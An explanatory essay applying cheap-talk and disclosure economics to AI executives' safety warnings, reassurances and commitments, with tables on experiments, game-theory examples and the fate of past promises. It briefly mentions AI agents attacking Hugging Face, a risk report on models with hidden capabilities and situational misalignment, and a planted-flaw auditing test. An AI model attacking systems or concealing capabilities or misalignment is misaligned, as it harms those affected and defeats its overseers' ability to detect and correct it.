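Experimenters can set a speaker's bias exactly, which nobody can do with a real executive. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles, over computer terminals. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most by matching the number, while the sender earned the most if the action exceeded it by a set amount. Both knew that amount, and no two students were paired more than once.

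The table compares the model's most informative prediction with what the students did. The first two columns give the correlation between the secret number and the message, a measure of how truthful senders were. The next two give the correlation between the message and the receiver's action, a measure of how much receivers trusted the message.

| Sender's bias | Truthfulness, predicted | Truthfulness, actual | Trust, predicted | Trust, actual |
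|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The model correctly predicts that truthfulness and trust both fall as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. But with a bias of 4, where it predicts that messages will be worthless, senders still revealed some information and receivers relied on it heavily.

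That reliance lowered the receivers' earnings. With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6 points a round. The actual receivers averaged 65.8, while senders earned 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages contained usable information. When senders claimed that the number was 5, it was 3.25 on average, and 44% of the time it was 1. Receivers would have done well to revise the claim downward by the right amount, but many believed too much of it. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds.

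Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess of truth-telling among students in Taiwan. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* sums up 25 years of such experiments and reports little or no support for the prediction that people communicate in broad categories. Senders tend instead to add something to the true number, which lets receivers infer more than the theory predicts.

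It matters why people tell the truth in these games, because if they dislike lying, executives might too. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) put players into two-person teams and had teammates explain to each other how they thought the team should play, which revealed their reasoning. Most senders who told the truth did so because they thought it would earn them the most, given how they expected receivers to respond, but those expectations were often wrong. Players' honesty in a separate task with no opponent poorly predicted their honesty in the game. Players also didn't behave differently when they knew the other side's earnings in that round wouldn't count.

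This makes the extra honesty seen in the laboratory a weak basis for trusting executives. The students had to guess how strangers would react to a message, while an AI company can employ lawyers and communications staff to work it out. The extra trust seems more likely to occur outside the laboratory, since most people are about as prepared to judge an executive's claims as the students were to judge the messages they received.

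### When silence means bad news

A company can stay silent about some things but cannot lie about them. For example, it can decline to publish an outside laboratory's report but would have trouble publishing a forged one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this branch of the theory to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. They concluded that companies will voluntarily reveal everything, even their bad results.

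Suppose a laboratory scores every company's system from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and each company decides whether to publish its own. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each system would score 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Customers can now infer that the silent companies scored below 50, or 25 on average, so those above 25 publish too. That lowers the average for the rest to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, customers could assume that any company that stayed silent had scored 0.

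In practice, companies withhold many bad results. One reason, from a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, is that disclosure can harm a company, for example by giving useful information to competitors. Suppose publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would. Only companies that scored above 20 will publish. A company that scored 18 would end up with 8 if it published and 10 if it stayed silent, because customers credit silent companies with the average of all scores below 20. AI companies can plausibly claim such harm, as Anthropic does when it withholds commercially sensitive safety information.

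Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent company may simply have nothing to report. Suppose that 30 of 120 companies never had their systems tested and can't prove that they weren't. Of the 90 that were tested, the 30 that scored below 33.3 keep quiet. Customers then see 60 silent companies. The untested half have an expected score of 50 and the other half averaged 16.7, so customers credit every silent company with 33.3. A company that scored 30 therefore does better by staying silent, while one that scored 40 does better by publishing.

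The more companies skip a test, the more easily others can hide bad results. If half the companies in the example were untested, tested companies with scores up to 41 would stay silent. Requiring companies to reveal which tests they had run, even without the results, would stop them from passing as untested. Companies with decent scores would then want to publish them to avoid being mistaken for companies with terrible scores.

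Unraveling also requires listeners to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game in which senders could disclose what they knew or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what it had concealed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

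Listeners to AI companies seldom get feedback of that kind, and they can easily miss what a company leaves unsaid. A system card with forty test results looks thorough, and few readers will know what other tests to ask about. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, note that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying less about limitations and safety risks.

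Their own experiment shows that incomplete information can still be useful if the seller doesn't select it. Participants could delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality. In some conditions they saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which also affected how well it worked. This still helped them avoid bad systems, although less so when most of the systems were bad. The researchers chose in advance which figure to reveal and used the same one for every system, whereas a company could pick a different figure for each model.

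### Vague promises about the climate

Companies' climate statements can be compared with results, because their emissions can be measured. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) analysed 14,584 annual reports published between 2010 and 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large companies in developed countries. They used ClimateBERT, a language model adapted to climate text, to find climate commitments and classify each as specific or non-specific. In an account for PRI, a responsible investment network, they explain that a specific commitment has numbers that someone could check. Their cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are non-specific, so a company with twelve commitments, nine of them non-specific, would score 0.75.

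Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and greater reputation risk. The study also linked initiatives in which investors engage directly with particular companies to less cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure frameworks still allowed it. These correlations don't establish that vague promises cause emissions, since companies with rising emissions may have more reason to be vague. But the correlation is enough for a listener to treat a high share of vague promises as a bad sign.

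In Crawford and Sobel's model, vague messages are believable and exact numbers are worthless, but nobody in the model can ever check a number. A company that promises to cut emissions by 30% by 2030 gives its critics a target to hold it to, as xAI did with its 50% limit on lying.

Researchers could already calculate the same index for AI companies' safety commitments. Testing whether it predicts anything would be much harder, because AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to emissions. Annual reports may also be the wrong place to look. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) describes companies that word their filings cautiously while exaggerating their AI capabilities in promotional videos and on social media.

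### When nobody knows the truth or the bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the executive knows exactly how safe the system is. Real executives have to pay to find out, as do the senders in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015). If a regulator will only ever believe "low" or "high", as in the two-message example, an executive who tests only to persuade the regulator has no reason to pay for a test that distinguishes 0.7 from 0.9. Distrust can therefore lead to weaker testing as well as vaguer statements, though companies also have other reasons to test, including wanting to avoid a disaster.

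Executives can also be sincerely wrong. Suppose the executive with a bias of 0.1 also overestimates safety by 0.2 without realising it, and the regulator knows about both errors. If a system's true safety is 0.3, the executive believes it is 0.5 and wants the regulator to act on 0.6. For the regulator, this is equivalent to a bias of 0.3, which exceeds the limit of 0.25, so the executive's statements carry no information. With the deliberate bias alone, the executive could still have conveyed two distinct messages. Overconfidence like that of the finance chiefs can therefore prevent communication even when the executive's interests differ only slightly from the regulator's.

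The model also assumes that the listener knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders with private biases advised the same receiver. The senders increasingly exaggerated over the rounds, and communication broke down. Hearing from several AI companies therefore doesn't guarantee getting closer to the truth.

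Jiang describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which investors don't know whether a stock analyst shares their interests or wants to talk the share price up. Bad news from the analyst can be credible, but good news can't be fully credible. To see why in a simplified version, suppose half of all executives are candid, the other half always say their systems are safe, and half of all systems are safe. Only a candid executive with an unsafe system gives a warning, so a listener can believe it completely. A reassurance is twice as likely when the system is safe as when it isn't, so hearing one raises the listener's confidence in the system's safety from 50% to 67%.

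Warnings have that advantage only if nobody has a reason to give a false one. Suppose instead that half of the executives are candid, a quarter always reassure, and a quarter always warn, perhaps because danger makes a product sound powerful. A listener is then 75% sure that the system is safe after a reassurance, and 75% sure that it is unsafe after a warning.

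## Why AI executives warn and why they reassure

To decide how much to discount a warning or a reassurance, a listener has to guess how many executives would give it whether or not it was true. Reassurances are easy to explain, because an AI company can get most of what it wants from customers, investors and governments more easily if they think its systems are safe. Warnings are harder to explain, since few companies tell the public that their own product might end civilization.

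### Four explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that executives believe what they say. Some of them warned about AI before they had AI products to sell. Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine Intelligence, Part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI ten months later. In 2014, Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon."

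If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, the heads of Nvidia and Amazon would have reason to join in, but they have mostly played the danger down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave. The comparison with these executives is rough, because a young company that must convince people its technology matters may gain more from dramatic warnings than an established one does.

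An executive can also be both sincere and self-interested. One who believes two warnings, one good for business and one bad for it, will probably repeat the first more often. A sincere warning can still be wrong, especially if people who overrate AI's power are more likely to found AI companies.

A second explanation is advertising, since a warning about what a model can do also tells customers how capable it is. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a program to help defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman competes with Anthropic, so he had his own reason to say this. But the announcement also summarized the model's benchmark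 results, which are more useful to a prospective customer than to someone patching software.

Advertising is a much better explanation for warnings about a model's capabilities than for warnings about its developer's limitations. A bank might well want a model that finds flaws in any software, but it has less reason to buy from a company that admits it doesn't know how to control the model's successors.

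Critics also suspect that AI executives warn about risk to bring about rules that burden rivals. A large company can spread the cost of a licence over more revenue than a small one can. The technology investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei responded with a rare post on X defending Anthropic's approach to regulation and how it talks about risk.

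In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues almost the reverse, that companies talk about distant catastrophes to avoid rules. He points out that policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. At the time, legislators were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that had already happened. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives began warning of extinction. That March, Musk and other executives also called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, the Commission's president was repeating the executives' language and praising voluntary rules designed by the companies.

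This shows that the warnings could have helped the companies, but not that the executives gave them for that reason. The outcome doesn't fit that motive especially well either, because the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the same companies that had been warning.

Companies' responses to specific bills are better evidence of their motives than their general calls for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Their opposition counts against the theory that they were warning about risk in order to get such rules. Anthropic cautiously favored an amended version, which is consistent with both that theory and sincere concern.

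The last explanation is recruitment. Some of the people best able to build advanced AI are afraid of it, and they may prefer an employer who shares that fear. Anthropic certainly treats hiring as a competition. According to Fortune, Amodei asks new hires to tell the rivals they turned down why they did so. There is little direct evidence that the warnings attract staff. If they do, the company gains employees who can see its internal work and will object if it doesn't act on the warnings, so insincere warnings would be harder to sustain.

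One person can have all four motives, but the motives would lead to warnings at different times. We would expect someone advertising a product to warn when launching it, and someone lobbying to warn when legislators are considering a bill. We would expect someone who believes the warnings to give them even when doing so hurts their own interests.

### The demand for reassurance

Business customers want to know that a model won't leak their data or damage their systems, and investors want to know that a disaster won't wipe out the value of their shares. In September 2026, Anthropic stressed the strength of its safeguards while it was preparing to sell shares and some of its staff were publicly warning of extinction, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

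Governments can stop a company from selling its product altogether. In June 2026, US government action took two of Anthropic's models offline, and *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the government's power to do this as a risk to the planned share sale. Fear of regulators is also much older than the current companies. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

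An executive who expects a lawsuit has another reason to be reassuring, because a plaintiff can use an admission of danger to argue that the company knew of the risk. But a plaintiff can also use a false assurance, so the executive has to avoid promising too much. A lawyer's safest advice may therefore be to say something vague or nothing at all.

Altman's statements became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind after seeing how AI developed. But his investors, customers and regulators had also become more important to him, and all were easier to deal with if he sounded optimistic.

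These pressures nearly all push in the same direction, so a listener can be fairly confident about which way to adjust a reassurance, but not about which way to adjust a warning.

### One statement, several audiences

Farrell and Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) models how a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest, depending on what the speaker stands to gain or lose with each audience.

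Suppose a new model is either dangerous and powerful or safe and modest, and only the executive knows which. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the executive gains if listeners believe "dangerous" instead of "safe". Investors pay more if they think the model is powerful, but the executive gains less from this if the model is modest, because investors will soon be disappointed. A regulator who thinks the model is dangerous will restrict it, and the restrictions hurt more if the model is modest and earns too little to cover their cost.

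| The truth | Investors | Regulator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Safe | +3 | −5 | −2 |

In private, the executive always tells investors "dangerous", because the executive gains from saying it whether or not it is true, and always tells the regulator "safe", so neither audience learns anything. In public, the executive gains 2 by saying "dangerous" when it is true and loses 2 when it is false, so the public statement is honest.

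Now suppose investors fear lawsuits, so the executive loses 4 whenever they believe the company's model is dangerous. The regulator offers help with securing dangerous models. The help is worth 1 to a company that needs it and wastes time worth 3 at one that doesn't. In private, the executive tells the regulator the truth. With investors listening, the executive loses 3 by saying "dangerous" if it is true and 7 if it is false, so the executive always says "safe" and the regulator learns nothing.

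Which example is closer to reality depends on whether investors take warnings of danger as a sign of power or of liability, and they probably do some of both. An executive can also avoid the constraint of speaking publicly by aiming different parts of a statement at different audiences. For example, a company can warn about future systems while calling the risk from current ones low. Both claims may be true, but legislators will pay more attention to the first and customers to the second, and neither group has much reason to object to the claim aimed at the other.

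Some audiences notice explanations that others ignore. According to R&D World, while Anthropic was discussing a possible pause in AI development, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that leading AI companies would need access to capital and that public markets suited them well. Wanting both a pause and money is consistent, but someone who heard only one of these messages would get a poor idea of the company's plans.

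### How investors treat good and bad news

Accounting researchers have an advantage over anyone studying AI safety because they can compare companies' earnings forecasts with the actual figures the companies later report.

Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, divided the statements managers make alongside earnings forecasts into general "soft talk" and verifiable statements about the future. Investors always learned something from forecasts of bad news, but they learned from forecasts of good news only if managers added verifiable statements. Managers were more likely to add these to good news than to bad. By that standard, an executive's claim that safeguards are improving deserves little weight without a figure and a date.

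Investors have reason to be wary of good news because managers tend to hold back bad news. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) found that share prices fell more on bad announcements than they rose on good ones. They expected this pattern if managers released good news quickly but let bad news build up, because each bad announcement would then contain more news. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule against giving selected investors important news first.

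A later study, *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, used the amount that traders were betting against companies' shares to estimate how much undisclosed bad news managers had. Managers who seemed to have more bad news disclosed less of it. This tendency was weaker where the risk of litigation was high and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price. Scrutiny may also discourage withholding. George Mason University's *‘Nothing to see here’* (2025) describes research linking closer monitoring by short sellers, analysts and long-term investors to faster disclosure of bad news.

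Bad news can still be biased. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002 working paper; final version published in 2005) studied 955 annual earnings forecasts by 600 US companies between 1996 and 2000. It measured how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using factors such as disagreement among analysts, because investors can't easily tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one when earnings are unpredictable.

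Rogers and Stocken found that where bias was hard to detect, companies in financial distress gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms gave more pessimistic forecasts than companies in less concentrated industries, which fits the theory that they wanted to discourage competitors from entering. Investors immediately corrected for the predictable bias in good news, but they took bad news at face value at first, and prices adjusted later. Rogers and Stocken found no evidence that the bad news was less biased than the good.

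A few firms dominate advanced AI, and safety forecasts are much harder to check than earnings forecasts, so listeners should take seriously the possibility of strategic pessimism. The parallel is inexact because a low earnings forecast makes a market look unattractive, while a warning that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful might attract competitors. Such a warning could still discourage competitors if they expect the danger to bring expensive regulation.

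### Whether a warning is against interest

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker, because few would lie to their own disadvantage. An AI executive's warning often looks like such a statement, but it isn't always clear that the warning hurts the executive's company.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, and Altman and Musk publicly supported him. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that AI-related shares fell around the world on the next trading day. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, so the immediate losses fell on other companies' shareholders. Investors were also reacting to the prospect of slower growth, which is different from believing that AI is dangerous.

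Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily object to the calls, since the companies weren't promising to stop buying computing power or training models. Anthropic had made $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months through August. Four days before Altman endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI had told reporters that it was training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Fortune (2026). But Altman also said that an IPO, a first sale of shares to the public, would be "ill-advised" at that point, and he postponed OpenAI's until at least 2027. That could be a real sacrifice, though a company can have many reasons for such a delay.

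Calls for everyone to slow down are particularly hard to interpret. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged a global pause in June 2026. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead* quotes the company's argument that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" and would merely change who was in front. This is a reasonable argument for someone who wants the whole industry to slow down, but it also suits a leading company, since a joint pause would set it back less than pausing alone and might preserve its lead. The call is therefore weak evidence of whether the company is sincere or calculating.

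A warning is most clearly against a company's interest when it concerns a specific failure of its current product. Admitting that a safeguard misses one attack in ten gives customers a reason to switch to a competitor, whereas saying that some company's AI may someday escape human control does not.

### What warnings cost in 2026

General warnings had some consequences for the companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. His letter, as quoted in Scherer's *Block the IPO* (2026), cited the company's own statements that AI development "may now exceed society's capacity to understand and control the resulting systems".

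Levine oversees city pension funds with about $330 billion in assets, and he warned that a catastrophic accident after the sale could badly damage the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). But he could only ask Anthropic to pause the sale. The city's existing stake in the company was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, and Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

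Levine might have sent Anthropic a letter even if the company had stayed quiet about risk. In May, he and two other pension officials had objected to SpaceX's planned share sale because its proposed structure gave management too much power, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). Anthropic's warnings gave him another argument, but he was already willing to challenge a large share sale on other grounds.

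Within a week of the September calls to slow down, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the suit, filed on September 18, alleges that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit challenges the executives' apparent agreement rather than their claims about danger. An executive who warns alone therefore faces less antitrust risk than one who proposes that competitors slow down together, even if the joint proposal would do more for safety.

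On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remarks, Musk's remark about a demon and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper that says advanced AI could "permanently destroy humanity", and milder comments by Zuckerberg about keeping superintelligence under human control. The plaintiffs agree with the warnings and use them to argue that the companies know they can't control what they are building.

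A lawsuit like this gives executives a reason to say less. The effect may be strongest on people who have never warned about AI, because Altman and Musk already have decade-old warnings on record, and one more adds little to the case against them. Both suits are recent, and their eventual cost to the companies is unknown. These costs don't prove that the warnings were sincere, because executives who warned in 2015 or 2023 could hardly have expected them.

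### When a warning speeds up a rival

A company can also lose part of its lead by issuing a warning. Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, models a laboratory that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its system. The laboratory can publish the evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake a finding. A public warning prompts defenders to fix the problem. It also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory's system is advanced, because laboratories with more advanced systems are more likely to find dangerous capabilities.

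In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced. The rival gains 10 from speeding up its research if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up also lowers its payoff by 3, and by another 3 for the added risk once it knows the danger is real. It then speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

The laboratory gains 4 from warning, including any outside reward. By reporting, it loses an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1.

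If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced laboratories would be as willing to warn as the others. They would then issue 70% of warnings, and the rival would want to speed up after hearing one. If the rival always reacted, an advanced laboratory would warn only when its reporting cost was below 1, while others would warn at any cost below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only about 44% of warnings, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile for the rival. In the model's equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

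The table shows what happens if the benefit of warning rises to 7, or if it stays at 4 but the laboratory can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. In the example, a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, a confidential one lowers it by 2, and a rival that speeds up after the danger is known raises it by 4. The last row averages over all projects, including the 80% with no dangerous finding.

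| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 | Benefit of 4, with confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a finding | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a finding | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The most advanced laboratories are the most likely to hide a dangerous finding, so their silence shouldn't reassure anyone. Rewarding warnings leads to more warnings but also more racing, and if the reward is large enough, the racing does more harm than the warnings prevent.

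The motive behind a warning affects whether it reduces risk, as well as whether it is credible. Ding proves that if a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower risk of accidents, its voluntary warnings must reduce that risk overall. The laboratory suffers from accidents too, so it would have no reason to publish a warning that it expected to make them more likely. If the laboratory also gains publicity, this guarantee no longer holds, and in this model a truthful warning issued partly as advertising can increase the overall risk.

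The model covers verified findings, such as a demonstrated ability to break into software, but not forecasts of extinction, which nobody can verify. It also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about the laboratory's progress, whereas Anthropic's April announcement included benchmark results. If the laboratory's lead were too large to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. There is little evidence yet that warnings have the effect the model predicts. OpenAI expanded its program giving trusted cybersecurity users access to its models shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding notes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

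### Costly signals

A company can make its concern about risk more believable by doing something that would be a net loss for a company that didn't share the concern. Suppose pausing a model costs $5 million and brings publicity worth $3 million. A company that values the added safety at $6 million comes out $4 million ahead, while one that doesn't care about safety loses $2 million, so only the first will pause. If the publicity were worth $7 million, both would pause, and observers couldn't tell from the pause which company cared about safety.

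*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adapts four kinds of costly signal from international relations research to AI. They differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether it can recover any of it.

Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically damaging to break. Several AI companies have published promises to stop under specified conditions. Meta, for example, wrote in 2025 that "we will stop development" of a system that reached a critical level of risk Meta couldn't reduce. Senator Bernie Sanders has since quoted such promises in a letter accusing the companies of betrayal. This kind of penalty makes a commitment harder to break, but Sanders' criticism alone may not be enough to hold the companies to theirs, especially if customers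 and investors don't mind.

Sunk costs are those the sender bears at the start and can't recover. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Kahn notes, and it can't get those weeks back however well it does later. But the attack was already public, and even a company with little interest in safety might have paused to limit the damage to its reputation. The same pause before any incident would have been a much stronger signal.

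Installment costs are those the sender of a signal incurs over time. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access is an example, because the evaluators could find something embarrassing at any time while the arrangement continues. Anthropic had incurred very little of this cost when it announced the decision, so the arrangement becomes more informative the longer it lasts, particularly if Anthropic maintains it after a critical report.

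Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can offset them later through its own actions. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and it could expect to recover some of them if better safeguards allowed it to sell similar models more widely. The restriction is therefore cheaper for a company that can build good safeguards, but also for one that is willing to declare its safeguards good enough too early. Outsiders need some way to check the safeguards before giving the company full credit.

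## What became of earlier claims about AI safety

Some of AI companies' promises and forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. The table lists eight, with the evidence that would settle each and its status as of early December 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | What would settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | Experts accept the solution | Unsolved, due July 2027 |
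| OpenAI, July 2023 | Devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to that problem | Its computing records | The team created for it got far less |
| Google and six others, July 2023 | Publish a report on every significant new model | A report comes out with the model | Google was late with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures can't keep up | Training stops when they fall behind | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
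| Meta, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The document | Met |
| xAI, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The document | Draft on time, full version in August 2025 |
| Amodei, April 2025 | By 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | Blind tests on models with known flaws | Not shown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | The evaluators start work | Met in October 2026 |

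### Solving alignment in four years

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they admitted that nobody had a solution, called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said that success wasn't guaranteed. They also set an unusually clear test: the evidence had to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

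OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI still has seven months to meet the original deadline, but no such consensus is close. Researchers still argue about whether a company can rule out misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in today's models.

OpenAI's promise about computing power is hard to assess. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of them said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year.

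Those readings differ a lot, but under all of them the promised share of OpenAI's computing power shrinks over time, because the promise covered only what the company had secured "to date". If its computing power tripled every year, it would have 27 times as much in the fourth year as in the first. By then, 20% of the original amount would be about 0.7% of the total, and 5% would be less than 0.2%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while using less than 1% of that year's computing power on the problem.

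OpenAI dedicated the 20% of computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it didn't promise the whole amount to the new team. In August 2024, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company. That is a different promise, because in the original announcement OpenAI had treated work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI divides its computing power to check either version.

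### Looking inside models by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nobody can list every problem a model has, so the share detected can't be calculated. But Amodei described an experiment that suggests a workable test. One team deliberately put a flaw into a model, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Repeating this with many kinds of flaws would produce a detection rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

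Anthropic doesn't appear to have reached the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, warned that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believed, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. A company that could reliably detect most problems would have less reason to give these warnings. The deadline is less than a month away if "by 2027" means before the year starts, or about thirteen months away if it means by the end of the year.

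### Promises to pause

Anthropic said in September 2023 that its new Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each.

Anthropic weakened the policy in stages. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level before developing models at the level below. It also added an exception allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to build a dangerous system without comparable ones. With the third version, in February 2026, it gave up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

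Anthropic never announced that the conditions for a pause had arisen, so as far as the record shows, it withdrew its pledge rather than broke it. The difference wouldn't matter much to someone who relied on the pledge in 2023, because a promise to stop at a dangerous moment is useful only if it lasts until that moment. Giving up the pledge didn't prevent Anthropic from later pausing the general release of new advanced models, but the original pledge went further because it covered training as well as release.

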